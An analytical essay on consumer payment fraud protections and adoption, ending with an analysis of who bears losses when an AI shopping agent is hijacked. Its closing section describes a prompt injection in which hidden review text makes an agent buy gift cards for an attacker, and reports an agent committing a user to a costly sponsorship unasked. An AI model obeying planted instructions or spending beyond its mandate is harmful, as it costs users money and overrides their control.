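Most loss caps took effect too long ago for good data to exist. Britain's October 2024 rule on refunding victims of authorised payment fraud is an exception.

The victim's bank must normally refund the money within five business days. The bank that held the criminal's account must cover half of the refund, whereas previously it generally paid nothing. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim and can refuse a claim if the customer was extremely careless, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the scam.

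The rule caps refunds at £85,000, so customers can still lose any amount above that. The regulator first planned a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit affects few people, since more than 99 per cent of eligible claims are below it. The exclusions matter more, because the rule gives victims no right to a refund for payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between their own accounts.

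The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) used data from banks that handle 95 per cent of payments on Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant transfers.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
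| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

Scam losses fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. Banks refunded a larger share of a smaller total, so the amount they paid hardly changed. They spent another £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and complying with the rule.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88 per cent of their money, or £316 million, in the rule's first eighteen months, but that figure leaves out claims the banks judged ineligible. The 65 per cent figure includes them, so it is closer to what an average victim can expect.

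The fall in losses also seems to contradict the 19 per cent rise in authorised payment fraud that UK Finance reported for 2025, largely because the two figures date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and Frontier Economics counts it when it happens. People who fall for a fake investment may take a year or more to realise it, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably came from scams that predate the rule. For the same reason, the 21 per cent figure covers only scams that victims reported within six months, and it is too early to know whether investment scams have fallen.

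The five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their payments, and so had the most to lose, cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent, and some did not cut it at all. Banks also told the evaluators that the rule had led them to bring in or speed up measures such as holding suspicious payments.

This is what we would expect if liability gives banks a reason to fight fraud. Some of the improvement at the worst banks could be a return to normal after a bad year, and there was no comparison group because the rule applied to every bank at once. But chance alone is unlikely to have produced cuts of more than half at all five.

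Criminals also moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from scams involving payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, and if scams that take longer to report have fallen as much as the others, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits exceed the costs, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

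There is much less evidence that the rule made people more willing to send money. The value sent through Faster Payments rose by roughly a fifth, judging by the changes in total losses and in losses per £1 million, but it was already growing before the rule. The evaluators found no sign that the rule had increased confidence. In a survey in January 2025, only 24 per cent of consumers knew that the rule existed, so it can't have reassured the rest.

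In this case, fraud fell while most customers didn't know about their new protection, which fits the view that caps work by changing what banks do. A well-advertised cap could still work by reducing customers' fear. Card networks advertised their zero-liability promises, whereas the British regulator's rule got little advertising.

### Careless customers and careless banks

Banks have long objected that refunds create moral hazard, meaning that people take fewer precautions when someone else pays for the damage. Customers might stop checking whom they are paying, or falsely report fraud to get their money back. If enough of them did, a cap would increase fraud and make the service more expensive for everyone.

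Anderson reported an estimate that false claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year under the strict refund rules for cash machines. About 10,000 American banks belonged to the card networks, so the total may have been around $150 million a year, or 60 cents per American, which is small for a system that most adults used.

In Britain, banks rejected about 3 per cent of scam claims by value because the customer had been too careless, and 0.5 per cent because the customer had made up the fraud. Frontier Economics found no evidence that people had become less careful.

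These numbers should reassure banks only a little. Banks told the evaluators that carelessness is hard to prove, and a few suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to reject them. One bank rejected more than a quarter of claims for carelessness, while others never did, so the average depends heavily on how each bank applies the test. Awareness of the rule is also low, and people who don't know that they will get a refund have no reason to become careless. This could change as they find out.

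Refunds for stolen card numbers probably create less moral hazard than refunds for scams, since a cardholder can do little to stop a thief from hacking a shop's records, while someone about to send £5,000 to a stranger can stop and ask a friend. Small deductions from refunds, such as the American $50 or the British £100, are meant to keep customers somewhat careful. The zero-liability promises removed the deduction for cards, which suggests that the card networks expected to gain more from customers' trust than they would lose to carelessness.

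Moral hazard also affects banks. When British customers had to pay for phantom withdrawals, their banks had little reason to find out what caused them. It therefore makes sense to put most of the loss on whoever can prevent more fraud for the same effort. That is usually the bank or the merchant for card theft, but it is less obvious for scams. Some critics of the British rule want social media and telephone companies to pay as well, because many scams start on their services.

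### How much of adoption can a cap explain?

A cap explains very little about why people started using cards and cash machines, since both became common without one. It may explain more about how many people eventually used them, and the European survey allows a rough estimate. In 2012, 15 to 18 per cent of internet users said cybercrime made them less likely to bank or shop online. If half of these people had actually stayed away, and a better guarantee had won them all back, the share of internet users who banked or shopped online would have risen by 7 to 9 percentage points.

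The gain from a better guarantee would probably have been smaller, because many people would not have heard of it and others were worried about more than money. The gain from having any cap at all could have been larger, because Europe already had one when the survey took place. Under 10 percentage points seems a reasonable guess for the direct effect on fear, but the evidence is too weak to rule out twice that.

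The indirect effect may be more important in the long run. A cap that makes banks cut fraud also protects customers who don't know the cap exists, and lower fraud makes a payment system cheaper to run. PayPal's margins in 2000 show that uncontrolled fraud can bring a service close to failing. But banks can have other reasons to fight fraud, such as keeping their customers, so lower fraud can't be attributed entirely to a cap either.

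The systems that grew without a legal cap on customers' losses mostly had practical limits on what a thief could take. A credit card has a credit limit, and a cash machine pays out only so much a day. British customers who lost money in disputed withdrawals were angry, but few were ruined. Their experience suggests that people will accept some uninsured risk for convenience when each loss is small, but it doesn't show whether they would accept the same risk with their life savings. It is therefore a better guide to the adoption of agents that can spend only $50 at a time than of agents with access to a savings account.

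## Were reputation, insurance and reversible payment also necessary?

Loss caps explain little of why people first took up cards and cash machines, so something else may have made these systems acceptable. Online markets had seller ratings, payment companies refunded customers out of their fees, and banks could often reverse a bad transfer. All of these probably helped somewhere. The best way to test whether one of them is necessary is to look for systems that managed without it, since one clear success shows that it isn't.

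### What a good name was worth on eBay

Buyers on the auction site eBay normally paid first and then waited for a stranger to post the goods. To reduce the risk, eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other after every sale. Next to the goods, it displayed the seller's score, which was the number of people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one.

Sellers with high scores often get higher prices, but they may also have nicer goods or write better descriptions. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) isolated the effect of the score with a randomised experiment. One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He paired similar lots and randomly chose which to sell under his own name and which under one of seven new names with no history. Both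 lots had the same starting price but went on sale in different weeks so that bidders wouldn't notice the connection.

Across 198 pairs, lots under the established name sold 63 per cent of the time and the others 56 per cent. After allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot of $14.99. This premium is modest and uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to almost 19 per cent. Some of it may come from loyal customers, who were more common among bidders on Swanson's own listings.

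Even a small premium gives sellers a reason to be honest if they plan to stay. Suppose Swanson had lost his premium by sending a buyer worthless cards for $14.99. He would have earned $1.23 less on every later sale, so after 13 sales the fraud would have cost him more than it brought in. But losing the premium would not have deterred a seller who planned to leave the next week, and a cheat could always register again under a new name.

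Buyers also seem to have overlooked warnings. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings. Those sellers sold 14 of 35 lots, against 16 of 35 for sellers without negative ratings, with no clear difference in price. The test was small, but the researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score. eBay grew anyway, so even a flawed reputation system may be good enough when most sellers are honest.

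Ratings don't deter a thief who pays with a stolen card number, because the thief appears under the cardholder's name, has no score to lose and need never deal with the same shop again. Cards spread without such ratings because customers could dispute a payment and banks could stop serving a bad merchant. Someone who plants instructions for an agent in a hotel review is in much the same position as the card thief. Reputation can put pressure on the website that displays the review and on the agent's developer, but it will hardly deter the attacker.

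### Money held until the parcel arrives

Escrow lets people buy from a seller they have no reason to trust. A third party holds the buyer's money and passes it on only after the goods arrive. The Chinese company Alibaba set up a payment service, Alipay, for this purpose in 2004, a year after it opened its online marketplace Taobao. Alibaba's *Form F-1*, a prospectus for investors, cites trust between buyers and sellers as the reason.

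Alipay held each payment until the buyer confirmed receipt, or until ten days after shipment if the buyer did nothing, according to TechNode's *Alipay's Ten Years From Payment Service to Online Finance Pioneer* (2014). A seller could no longer take the money and disappear, as long as the buyer complained in time. By the end of 2014, Alipay had more than 300 million users, about half of China's internet users.

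It is hard to say how much of this growth was due to escrow. Dawn's *How Alibaba unlocked the door to online shopping in China* (2013) reported that a Boston Consulting Group consultant mostly credited Alipay and customer reviews on Taobao for the growth of Chinese online shopping. *Why Ebay Lost to Taobao in China* emphasises that Taobao charged no fees and had a built-in chat system, which let buyers question a seller before paying. Its evidence includes interviews with only ten users, and neither account settles the matter. By 2013, only 38 per cent of the money passing through Alipay came from Alibaba's own Chinese marketplaces. People were also using it for payments such as household bills, for which escrow is of little use.

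American eBay buyers could use escrow too, but Resnick and colleagues note that few did. Many buyers there could dispute a card payment instead, whereas credit cards were still uncommon in China when Alipay began. Escrow therefore looks like a good safeguard where buyers have no other way to get their money back, but online markets can grow without it. Escrow could also work for an agent that buys goods, provided that only the user can confirm delivery. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks the agent could use it to release the money.

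### Who insured the cardholder?

When a thief takes money from a bank account or card, the refund normally comes from the bank, or from a merchant through a chargeback. No insurance company has to be involved, although people often describe accounts and cards as insured. US federal deposit insurance pays depositors up to $250,000 each if their bank fails, but it pays nothing when a thief empties an account at a healthy bank.

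Economists call it self-insurance when a company pays losses out of its ordinary income because it expects to be able to afford them. American card fraud runs at about 10 cents per $100 spent, so covering someone who spends $20,000 a year costs about $20 on average. The fees merchants pay can easily cover that. PayPal's fees also more than covered its losses in 2001, and it later refunded unauthorised payments in full, even where the law would have let it make customers bear the first $50 of the loss.

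Self-insurance works because many small losses add up to a fairly predictable total. If frauds are independent and each of *n* payments has a small chance *p* of being fraudulent, a company can expect *np* frauds, give or take about √(*np*). At the European card rate of one in 6,500, a bank with a million payments a year expects about 154 frauds, typically varying by about 12, or 8 per cent. With 100 million payments, the variation falls to less than 1 per cent, so a bank of that size gains little by insuring against ordinary card theft. The calculation fails if thieves can use one weakness to rob thousands of customers at once, so agents may be harder to insure.

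A guarantee can be profitable. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) compares banks with car-rental companies, which accept liability for damage in return for $35 a day. If customers overestimate the risk of theft, they will pay more for protection than it costs to provide.

Guarantees do attract some dishonest customers. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), false claims made up 4.5 per cent of the money lost to fraud, roughly double their share a year earlier. The increase is worth watching, but thieves still account for much more of the losses.

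Insurance that customers bought for themselves was clearly not necessary. Banks sold identity-theft insurance only as an optional extra, for about $12 a month according to Florêncio and Herley. Cards, PayPal and online banking grew mainly because someone in the system could absorb the losses. Bank One closed its eMoneyMail service when it decided that absorbing them cost too much.

### Stealing a password is the easy part

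Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, argue that passwords matter less to thieves than a way to move the money out irreversibly. They start from the rule that American banks must refund unauthorised transfers. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could send her savings to a secret account of her own, report a theft and collect the same amount from the bank. Banks could not then afford to offer refunds. Since they do offer them, a password alone must rarely be enough to move money irreversibly.

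Banks' procedures at the time were consistent with this conclusion. To send money through Western Union, whose payments were final, a customer had to appear in person, show identification and sign. Cash machines required both a card and a PIN, and usually had a camera. Online transfers required much less, but the bank could often reverse them.

Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and forward it. Many mules believe they have found a work-from-home job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends the rest on by Western Union. When the victim notices, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule.

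| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank bears the loss. Mules are the scarce resource because each one typically handles a single transfer before the bank freezes the account. One network of infected computers was collecting about 300,000 banking passwords a year, far more than the number of new mules anyone could plausibly recruit.

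Other evidence also suggests that emptying a bank account with a stolen login was hard. Criminals offered stolen logins for at most about 5 per cent of the money in the accounts. In five thefts from American organisations, banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of the $5.0 million taken. But the five cases come from one journalist's reporting and may not be typical. The login prices are also only asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of an actual sale.

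The argument concerned American consumers in 2011, and thieves have gained faster ways to move money since. It also applies only when the thief acts without the customer, so it doesn't cover authorised payment fraud. But it still seems right that how much a thief can keep depends heavily on how long the bank has to undo the payment. A hijacked agent that pays by card leaves the bank more time than one that can send instant transfers.

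### Zelle grew without easy refunds

Zelle lets Americans send money between bank accounts within minutes. Seven large banks launched it in 2017 and own it through Early Warning Services. Its payments are generally "instant and irreversible", according to *A Fast and Easy Way to Lose Money* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. If adoption required reversible payment, Zelle should have struggled.

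Instead, the money sent through Zelle more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2023, to $806 billion. According to Zelle, users sent $1.2 trillion in 4.2 billion payments in 2025, and 100 million accounts used the service that December.

Many customers who lost money did not get it back. American law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments made through Zelle, but courts have not applied this rule to scams in which the customer sends the money. In 2020, JPMorgan Chase refunded three of 41,390 scam claims, and Wells Fargo refunded none of 25,061. Even when customers disputed payments as unauthorised, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America together refunded 38 per cent of the disputed value in 2023.

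| Payment method | Share of disputed money that the three banks refunded, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|
| Credit card | 47% |
| Debit card | 36% |
| Zelle | 26% |

The banks' refusals make some sense given Florêncio and Herley's argument. If a bank must refund a transfer it can't reverse, it has a strong reason to suspect the customer. Zelle points out that some claims are false and that others involve forgotten purchases or payments by relatives. But the Senate staff found that banks gave employees wide discretion to reject claims and told customers little about why. We can't tell from the figures how many of the rejected customers were honest.

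In June 2023, Zelle began requiring banks to refund victims of some scams in which the criminal impersonates a bank or official. Banks refunded $18.3 million under the rule in six months, about 15 to 20 per cent of the scam claims. Zelle was already the largest service of its kind in the US when the rule began, so the refunds can't explain how it grew that large.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges in a lawsuit that criminals stole more than $1 billion through Zelle between 2017 and 2023 (CBS News, *New York AG sues Zelle parent company*). She also alleges that Zelle waited until 2023 to adopt basic safeguards it had proposed four years earlier. In July 2026 a judge let the case proceed, and Zelle said it would appeal (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud*). If James is right, Zelle put growth ahead of safety, and that strategy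 succeeded commercially.

A billion dollars over seven years is small compared with the $806 billion that Zelle carried in 2023 alone. Zelle says that customers report fraud or scams on 0.02 per cent of payments, or one in 5,000. The European rate for confirmed card fraud is about one in 6,500. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but Zelle's users appear to run a risk roughly similar to cardholders', with a worse chance of a refund.

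Zelle is almost always free and is built into an app that customers already have. People also use it in ways that make irreversibility less of a problem. They commonly pay for rent, childcare and shared bills, and someone repaying a friend seldom needs a chargeback. Agents would often choose among sellers the user has never heard of, so Zelle is a doubtful precedent for them. However, nearly 30 per cent of the money sent through Zelle in 2025 went to or from small businesses.

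### Pix added refunds that seldom worked

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. It became part of daily life even faster than Zelle. By 2025 it was handling more than 250 million payments a day, according to Brownpipe's summary of a central bank press conference, *Resumo da coletiva de imprensa do BC sobre novas medidas de segurança*. That is more than one for every person in Brazil, although businesses make some of them.

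Brazil's central bank added a refund procedure to Pix in 2021. A victim reports the payment, the recipient's bank blocks whatever is left in the account, and the banks return it if they agree that it was fraud. But Pix is so fast that a thief can move the money on before the victim reports it. Only 9 per cent of the 2.5 million refund requests in 2023 succeeded, according to *Contribution to MED 2.0* (2024), a submission by the Brazilian consumer organisation Idec. There were another 1.6 million requests in the first five months of 2024, a monthly rate about 50 per cent higher than in 2023.

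Pix losses are less certain. W Fintechs, a fintech newsletter, cites an estimate of R$2.5 billion (about $500 million) lost to scams in 2023. Brazilians sent roughly R$17 trillion through Pix that year, which would put losses at about 1.5 centavos per R$100, well below the world average for cards. As with European bank transfers, this rate probably understates the risk to households because the total includes large business payments.

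Brazil has since tried to make refunds more effective. In October 2025 the central bank introduced a button that lets customers dispute a Pix payment in their banking app (Vixio, *Brazil's Pix Sets New Standard With Fraud Dispute Button*, 2025). A newer version of the refund procedure can also trace money from one account to the next. According to PagBrasil's *Pix MED 2.0*, banks have up to seven days to investigate. If they find any of the money, they can return it within 11 days of the complaint.

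Pix is the clearest evidence that a payment system can spread without reliable refunds. It was adopted across Brazil while more than nine in ten refund requests failed. Refunds probably did less to attract users than users' complaints did to improve refunds. The same may be true of Zelle, and of British cash machines before banks limited their customers' liability. Most mature payment systems have protections, so someone who looks only at those systems may wrongly conclude that the protections came first.

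### Cryptocurrency offers no guarantee at all

Most cryptocurrencies protect users even less than Zelle or Pix do, because no bank backs them. Whoever knows the secret key to some bitcoins can send them to anyone, and once the network has recorded the payment, nobody can reverse it. The law doesn't cap the owner's loss as it does for cards. Florêncio and Herley's bottleneck largely disappears, although a thief may still find it hard to turn a large sum into ordinary money.

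The thefts have been correspondingly large. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $3.4 billion stolen in 2025. Nearly half came from one attack in February on Bybit, an exchange where customers buy and store coins. Bybit covered the loss. Customers of Mt. Gox, an exchange that collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins, waited about ten years for partial repayment.

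Cryptocurrency spread anyway, but mostly as an investment. In the Federal Reserve's annual household survey, 12 per cent of American adults had held or used it in 2021 and 8 per cent in 2024. Only around 2 per cent had used it to buy something or send money. People may accept a higher risk of theft for the chance of a large gain than they would when buying groceries.

Cryptocurrency's rarity in shops is only weak evidence that people need refunds, because there are other reasons not to pay with it. Its price can fall 10 per cent in a day, fees have sometimes been high, and most Americans already have a card. Stablecoins, which aim to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, remove the problem of price swings. If they become common at ordinary checkouts without refund rights, the case that reversible payment is necessary will look even weaker.

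### A safer card protocol that few people used

In 1996, Visa and Mastercard announced Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), a much more secure way to pay online, and they published the full specification the next year. SET kept the card number from the merchant, so in principle a thief who broke into a shop's records would find no card numbers to steal.

SET did this by splitting each purchase into order details for the merchant and payment details for the bank. The customer's software computed a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. It then joined the two hashes, hashed the result and signed it with the customer's secret key:

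signature = Sign(H(H(payment) ‖ H(order)))

The merchant received the order and a hash of the payment details, and the bank received the payment details and a hash of the order. Both could check the signature to confirm that the payment belonged to this order and that the cardholder had approved it, without seeing the details sent only to the other.

Few shoppers used it. They had to install special software and obtain a digital certificate, and merchants and banks needed new systems. Browsers already had SSL, which encrypted the card number on its way to the shop. SSL didn't prove who the customer was or protect the number once the shop had stored it, but it required no effort from the customer. Within about five years, the card networks had moved to a simpler scheme in which the customer's bank could ask for a password.

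Customers had to do extra work to use SET, but most of the benefit went to merchants and banks. A cardholder who owed at most $50 after a theft had little reason to install software to prevent one. In this case, the loss cap may have slowed the adoption of better security. Agent developers could face a similar problem if they make their products safer by adding steps for users, particularly if someone else covers users' losses.

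### Flash lasted until something replaced it

Flash Player shows how long people will put up with software that keeps having new security flaws, though it was not a payment system. It was a free browser add-on from Adobe that played videos, games and animations. Attackers could use its flaws to run their own programs on a visitor's computer. As Adobe fixed these flaws, researchers found more, including over 300 in 2015. Nobody offered to compensate users for the damage.

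Most people kept Flash installed because much of the web didn't work without it. Google reported that 80 per cent of people using Chrome on a computer visited a page with Flash every day in 2014, and that this had fallen to 17 per cent by 2017. Apple had never allowed Flash on the iPhone, browser makers had begun to block it by default, and browsers could now play video without it. Adobe ended support in December 2020.

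Security problems helped end Flash, but only once a replacement existed. The decision to drop it lay mainly with Apple, Google and other companies that controlled devices and browsers, rather than with users. Browsing agents depend on similar gatekeepers, including banks and shops that can refuse to deal with them. An insecure product can therefore disappear within a few years even if many users are happy with it.

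### Ten systems, and too many possible explanations

| System | Protection for users | Benefit to users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American credit cards | No federal cap until 1970, then $50; chargebacks | Credit, and no need for cash | 68% of families had a bank card by 1998 |
| British cash machines | Daily limits, but no right to a refund at first | Cash when banks were closed | About 3 million transactions a day in 1992 |
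| PayPal | The company absorbed most losses | Quick payment to strangers | Survived heavy fraud and kept growing |
| eBay | Ratings, and escrow that few people used | Goods from distant sellers | Grew into a huge market |
| Alipay | Escrow | Safer purchases from unknown sellers | Over 300 million users by 2014 |
| Zelle | Refunds for unauthorised payments, though banks rejected many claims; few for scams | Free, fast transfers | $1.2 trillion sent in 2025 |
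| Pix | Refunds only if banks could find the money | Instant payment almost anywhere in Brazil | Over 250 million payments a day |
| Cryptocurrency | No general guarantee; some exchanges repaid customers | Hope of profit, and transfers without a bank | Common as an investment, rare in shops |
| SET | Strong security, on top of existing card protections | Little that shoppers would notice | Abandoned |
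| Flash | Security updates, but no compensation | Video and games | Nearly universal, then withdrawn |

Ratings, escrow, bought insurance and reversible payment were not necessary, because for each one, at least one system in the table became popular without it. Ratings and escrow still encouraged people to trade with strangers, and chargebacks let cardholders get their money back after a bad purchase. The ability of banks and payment companies to absorb losses seems more important than any of these, since it kept PayPal and the card networks in business through periods of heavy fraud.

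A clear benefit to the user comes closest to being necessary. Every system that spread had one, and SET, the only one that didn't spread, offered shoppers very little. This is partly hindsight, because a benefit is easy to find in anything that succeeded. The benefit also has to be large compared with what people already use, so the weak demand for browsing agents in 2025 is a more serious warning than the lack of a refund scheme.

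Some limit on losses may also be necessary, at least for everyday payments. The limit might be a legal cap, a company's promise or the small size of most payments. Cryptocurrency has no such limit, and few people use it for ordinary purchases. But there are several other possible explanations for that, and one case can't establish a rule. A few Zelle and Pix users have also lost large sums without a refund, so a payment system evidently doesn't have to protect everyone to become widely used.

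The table is much better for ruling out simple claims of necessity than for measuring how much each condition helped. Five conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and ten systems cover at most ten of them. The systems also differ in country, decade and price, and most are in the table because they became famous. A fairer sample would include dozens of forgotten services like eMoneyMail, and might show that poor protection made services fail more often than this table suggests.

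## Who pays when a hijacked agent spends a user's money?

Cards and PayPal survived heavy fraud largely because banks, merchants and payment companies could absorb the losses. It is not yet clear which of them has to absorb the losses from hijacked agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy printer ink with a saved card. Text hidden in a product review hijacks the agent, which instead buys $200 of gift cards and emails the codes to the attacker. By the time the user notices, the attacker has spent the gift cards.

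The shop delivered what the agent ordered, and the bank approved a payment made with genuine card details. American law has fairly clear rules for two situations that resemble a hijacked agent's purchase. If a thief steals a card, the customer loses little or nothing, but if a relative borrows the card and buys too much, the customer pays for everything.

### If the agent used a credit card

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the rules for credit cards in Regulation Z. The $50 cap applies only to unauthorised use. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines this as use by someone other than the cardholder, without "actual, implied, or apparent authority", from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The user got no benefit here, because the gift card codes went to the attacker. If the codes had gone to the user's own inbox, the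 bank could argue that the user had benefited by receiving $200 of gift cards.

Authority is harder to judge. Someone has actual authority if the cardholder gave permission, and implied authority if the permission follows from another request. For example, asking someone to book a trip implies permission to pay for the train. Apparent authority exists, even without permission, when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may use the card. In an appeals case on FindLaw, a company and American Express agreed that a woman who had used the company's card had neither actual nor implied authority. The court still had to decide whether she had apparent authority, because the company would lose its protection if she did.

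The user in the example asked for ink, so the agent had no actual authority to buy gift cards. But the user gave it a payment card, and a shop can't tell a hijacked agent's order from any other. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that apparent authority arguably extends to an agent that exceeds its instructions.

The official comments on Regulation Z give both the bank and the user an argument. If a cardholder gives a card to a relative or colleague who then exceeds the permission, the cardholder owes the full amount, unless they had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The bank would compare the agent to that relative or colleague. But a purchase is unauthorised if someone initiated it through fraud, and the user would argue that the attacker did so. If the user wins, they may not owe even the $50 that cardholders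 can be charged for unauthorised use, because they owe nothing when a person without authority orders online using only the details on the card.

These comments also assume that a person used the card. A court that treats the agent as a tool has to decide whose tool it was when it bought the gift cards. The user's claim seems stronger after a hijack than after an ordinary mistake by the agent, because a criminal caused the payment by deception. The card networks' zero-liability promises don't resolve the question, since they too cover only unauthorised purchases.

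Credit card users can also dispute goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Those grounds fit poorly when gift cards arrived exactly as ordered. If the dispute succeeds anyway, the merchant usually bears the loss, as Goodwin points out, and this merchant can't get the gift cards back.

### Debit cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrency

Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority, even if they appeared to have it, and the customer got no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave an "access device", such as a card or PIN. If that person exceeds the customer's permission, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes the customer fully liable, without the usual limits of $50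 and $500, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised.

An exception covers thieves who obtained the debit card or PIN by fraud. In the gift-card case, though, the attacker never obtained the user's card. The user willingly gave it to an agent that was working normally, and the attacker only influenced what the agent did with it. Regulation Z's comment on fraud, which applies to credit cards, also covers someone who starts a purchase by fraud without ever obtaining the card. The same hijacked purchase could therefore be easier to dispute on a credit card than on a debit card.

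The closest official example favours the user. In the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a customer gives a payment company debit card details to use its mobile wallet, and a criminal then hacks the customer's phone and sends money from the wallet. The CFPB counts the transfer as unauthorised, even though the customer shared the details willingly. A hijacked agent is much like the hacked wallet, but a bank could object that the agent placed the order itself, using access the user had granted. The CFPB wrote the FAQs before browsing agents were on sale, and they don't mention AI.

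Under the FAQs, a bank also can't make customers pay more because they were careless, or use its contract to take away their legal rights. So it couldn't declare that anyone who uses an agent loses protection, but it could still argue that a particular customer had given the agent actual authority.

If the agent paid the shop from the user's bank account, the arguments would usually be the same as for a debit card, because Regulation E covers most such transfers. Wire transfers, which people mostly use for large sums, come under state law. According to Goodwin, if the bank and the customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound even by an unauthorised order. A hijacked agent could well pass the bank's checks.

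The user probably has to bear the loss if the agent pays in cryptocurrency. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for American retail banks, warns that federal protections may not apply to some or all cryptocurrency payments. Its *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) adds that agents looking for lower fees may steer payments towards cryptocurrency. A user could then lose a card's protection without choosing to.

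| How the agent paid | Main argument for a refund | Main argument against | Who probably bears the $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The attacker started the purchase by fraud | The user gave the agent the card, and it exceeded its permission | Unsettled; often the merchant if the user gets a refund |
| Debit card or ordinary transfer | The hijack is like a hacked mobile wallet | The user gave the agent access | Unsettled, with a weaker claim for the user |
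| Wire transfer | The bank's security procedure was inadequate | The bank followed the agreed procedure | The user |
| Cryptocurrency | The wallet company may have promised a refund | No bank stands behind the payment, and nobody can reverse it | The user |

### Is the law already settled?

Goodwin considers the law on disputes between users and banks largely settled. In its view, customers who give their login or card details to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows unless they have withdrawn the permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association is more cautious, saying that it is uncertain how existing law applies and that customers "may be liable".

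Goodwin seems right about an agent that buys the wrong thing, since the comments on relatives and colleagues fit that case well. It is less convincing about hijacks, because its analysis covers only agents that exceed their instructions. When a criminal takes control of the agent, the provisions on fraud give the user a serious argument. Banks may still refuse these claims at first, and few people will sue over $200.

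Regulators have not settled who pays. In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments and had given no sign that they soon would. It thought new laws were unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration supports AI. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. These records would make disputes easier to investigate but would not settle who is liable.

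British law is similarly unclear. The law firm Freshfields (2026) noted in May that there was no guidance on who is liable for fraud involving payment agents. It suggested that regulators might follow the refund rule for authorised payment fraud. For now that is only an analogy, because the existing rule assumes that the criminal deceived a person and covers only bank transfers. It wouldn't help someone whose agent bought gift cards with a debit or credit card.

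In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund most payments the customer didn't consent to. A record that someone used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. These rules should help hijack victims, but the directive dates from 2015 and doesn't specify whether permission for an agent to shop counts as consent to everything it buys.

### A hijack, a mistake or a lie?

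The same $200 charge could have two other causes. The agent might have misread a request to compare gift cards and bought some. Or the user might have asked for the gift cards, spent them and blamed the agent. In all three cases the bank sees a genuine card, a familiar customer and a shop that delivered.

| What happened | Who caused it | What US law suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack | A criminal | Unsettled |
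| Honest mistake | The agent, perhaps helped by a vague instruction | The user is probably liable to the bank, but may have a claim against the agent's provider |
| False claim | The user | The user owes everything, if anyone can prove it |

An agent can also make expensive mistakes without being hijacked. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

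It can also be unclear whether the agent made a mistake at all. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and check in bags again. The booking meets every condition the user set, but the user could argue that they shouldn't have had to ask for a usable ticket. Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers, and the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may end up paying for agents' errors. A badly chosen flight seems unlikely to count as an "incorrect" transfer, because the bank transferred exactly the amount it was told to.

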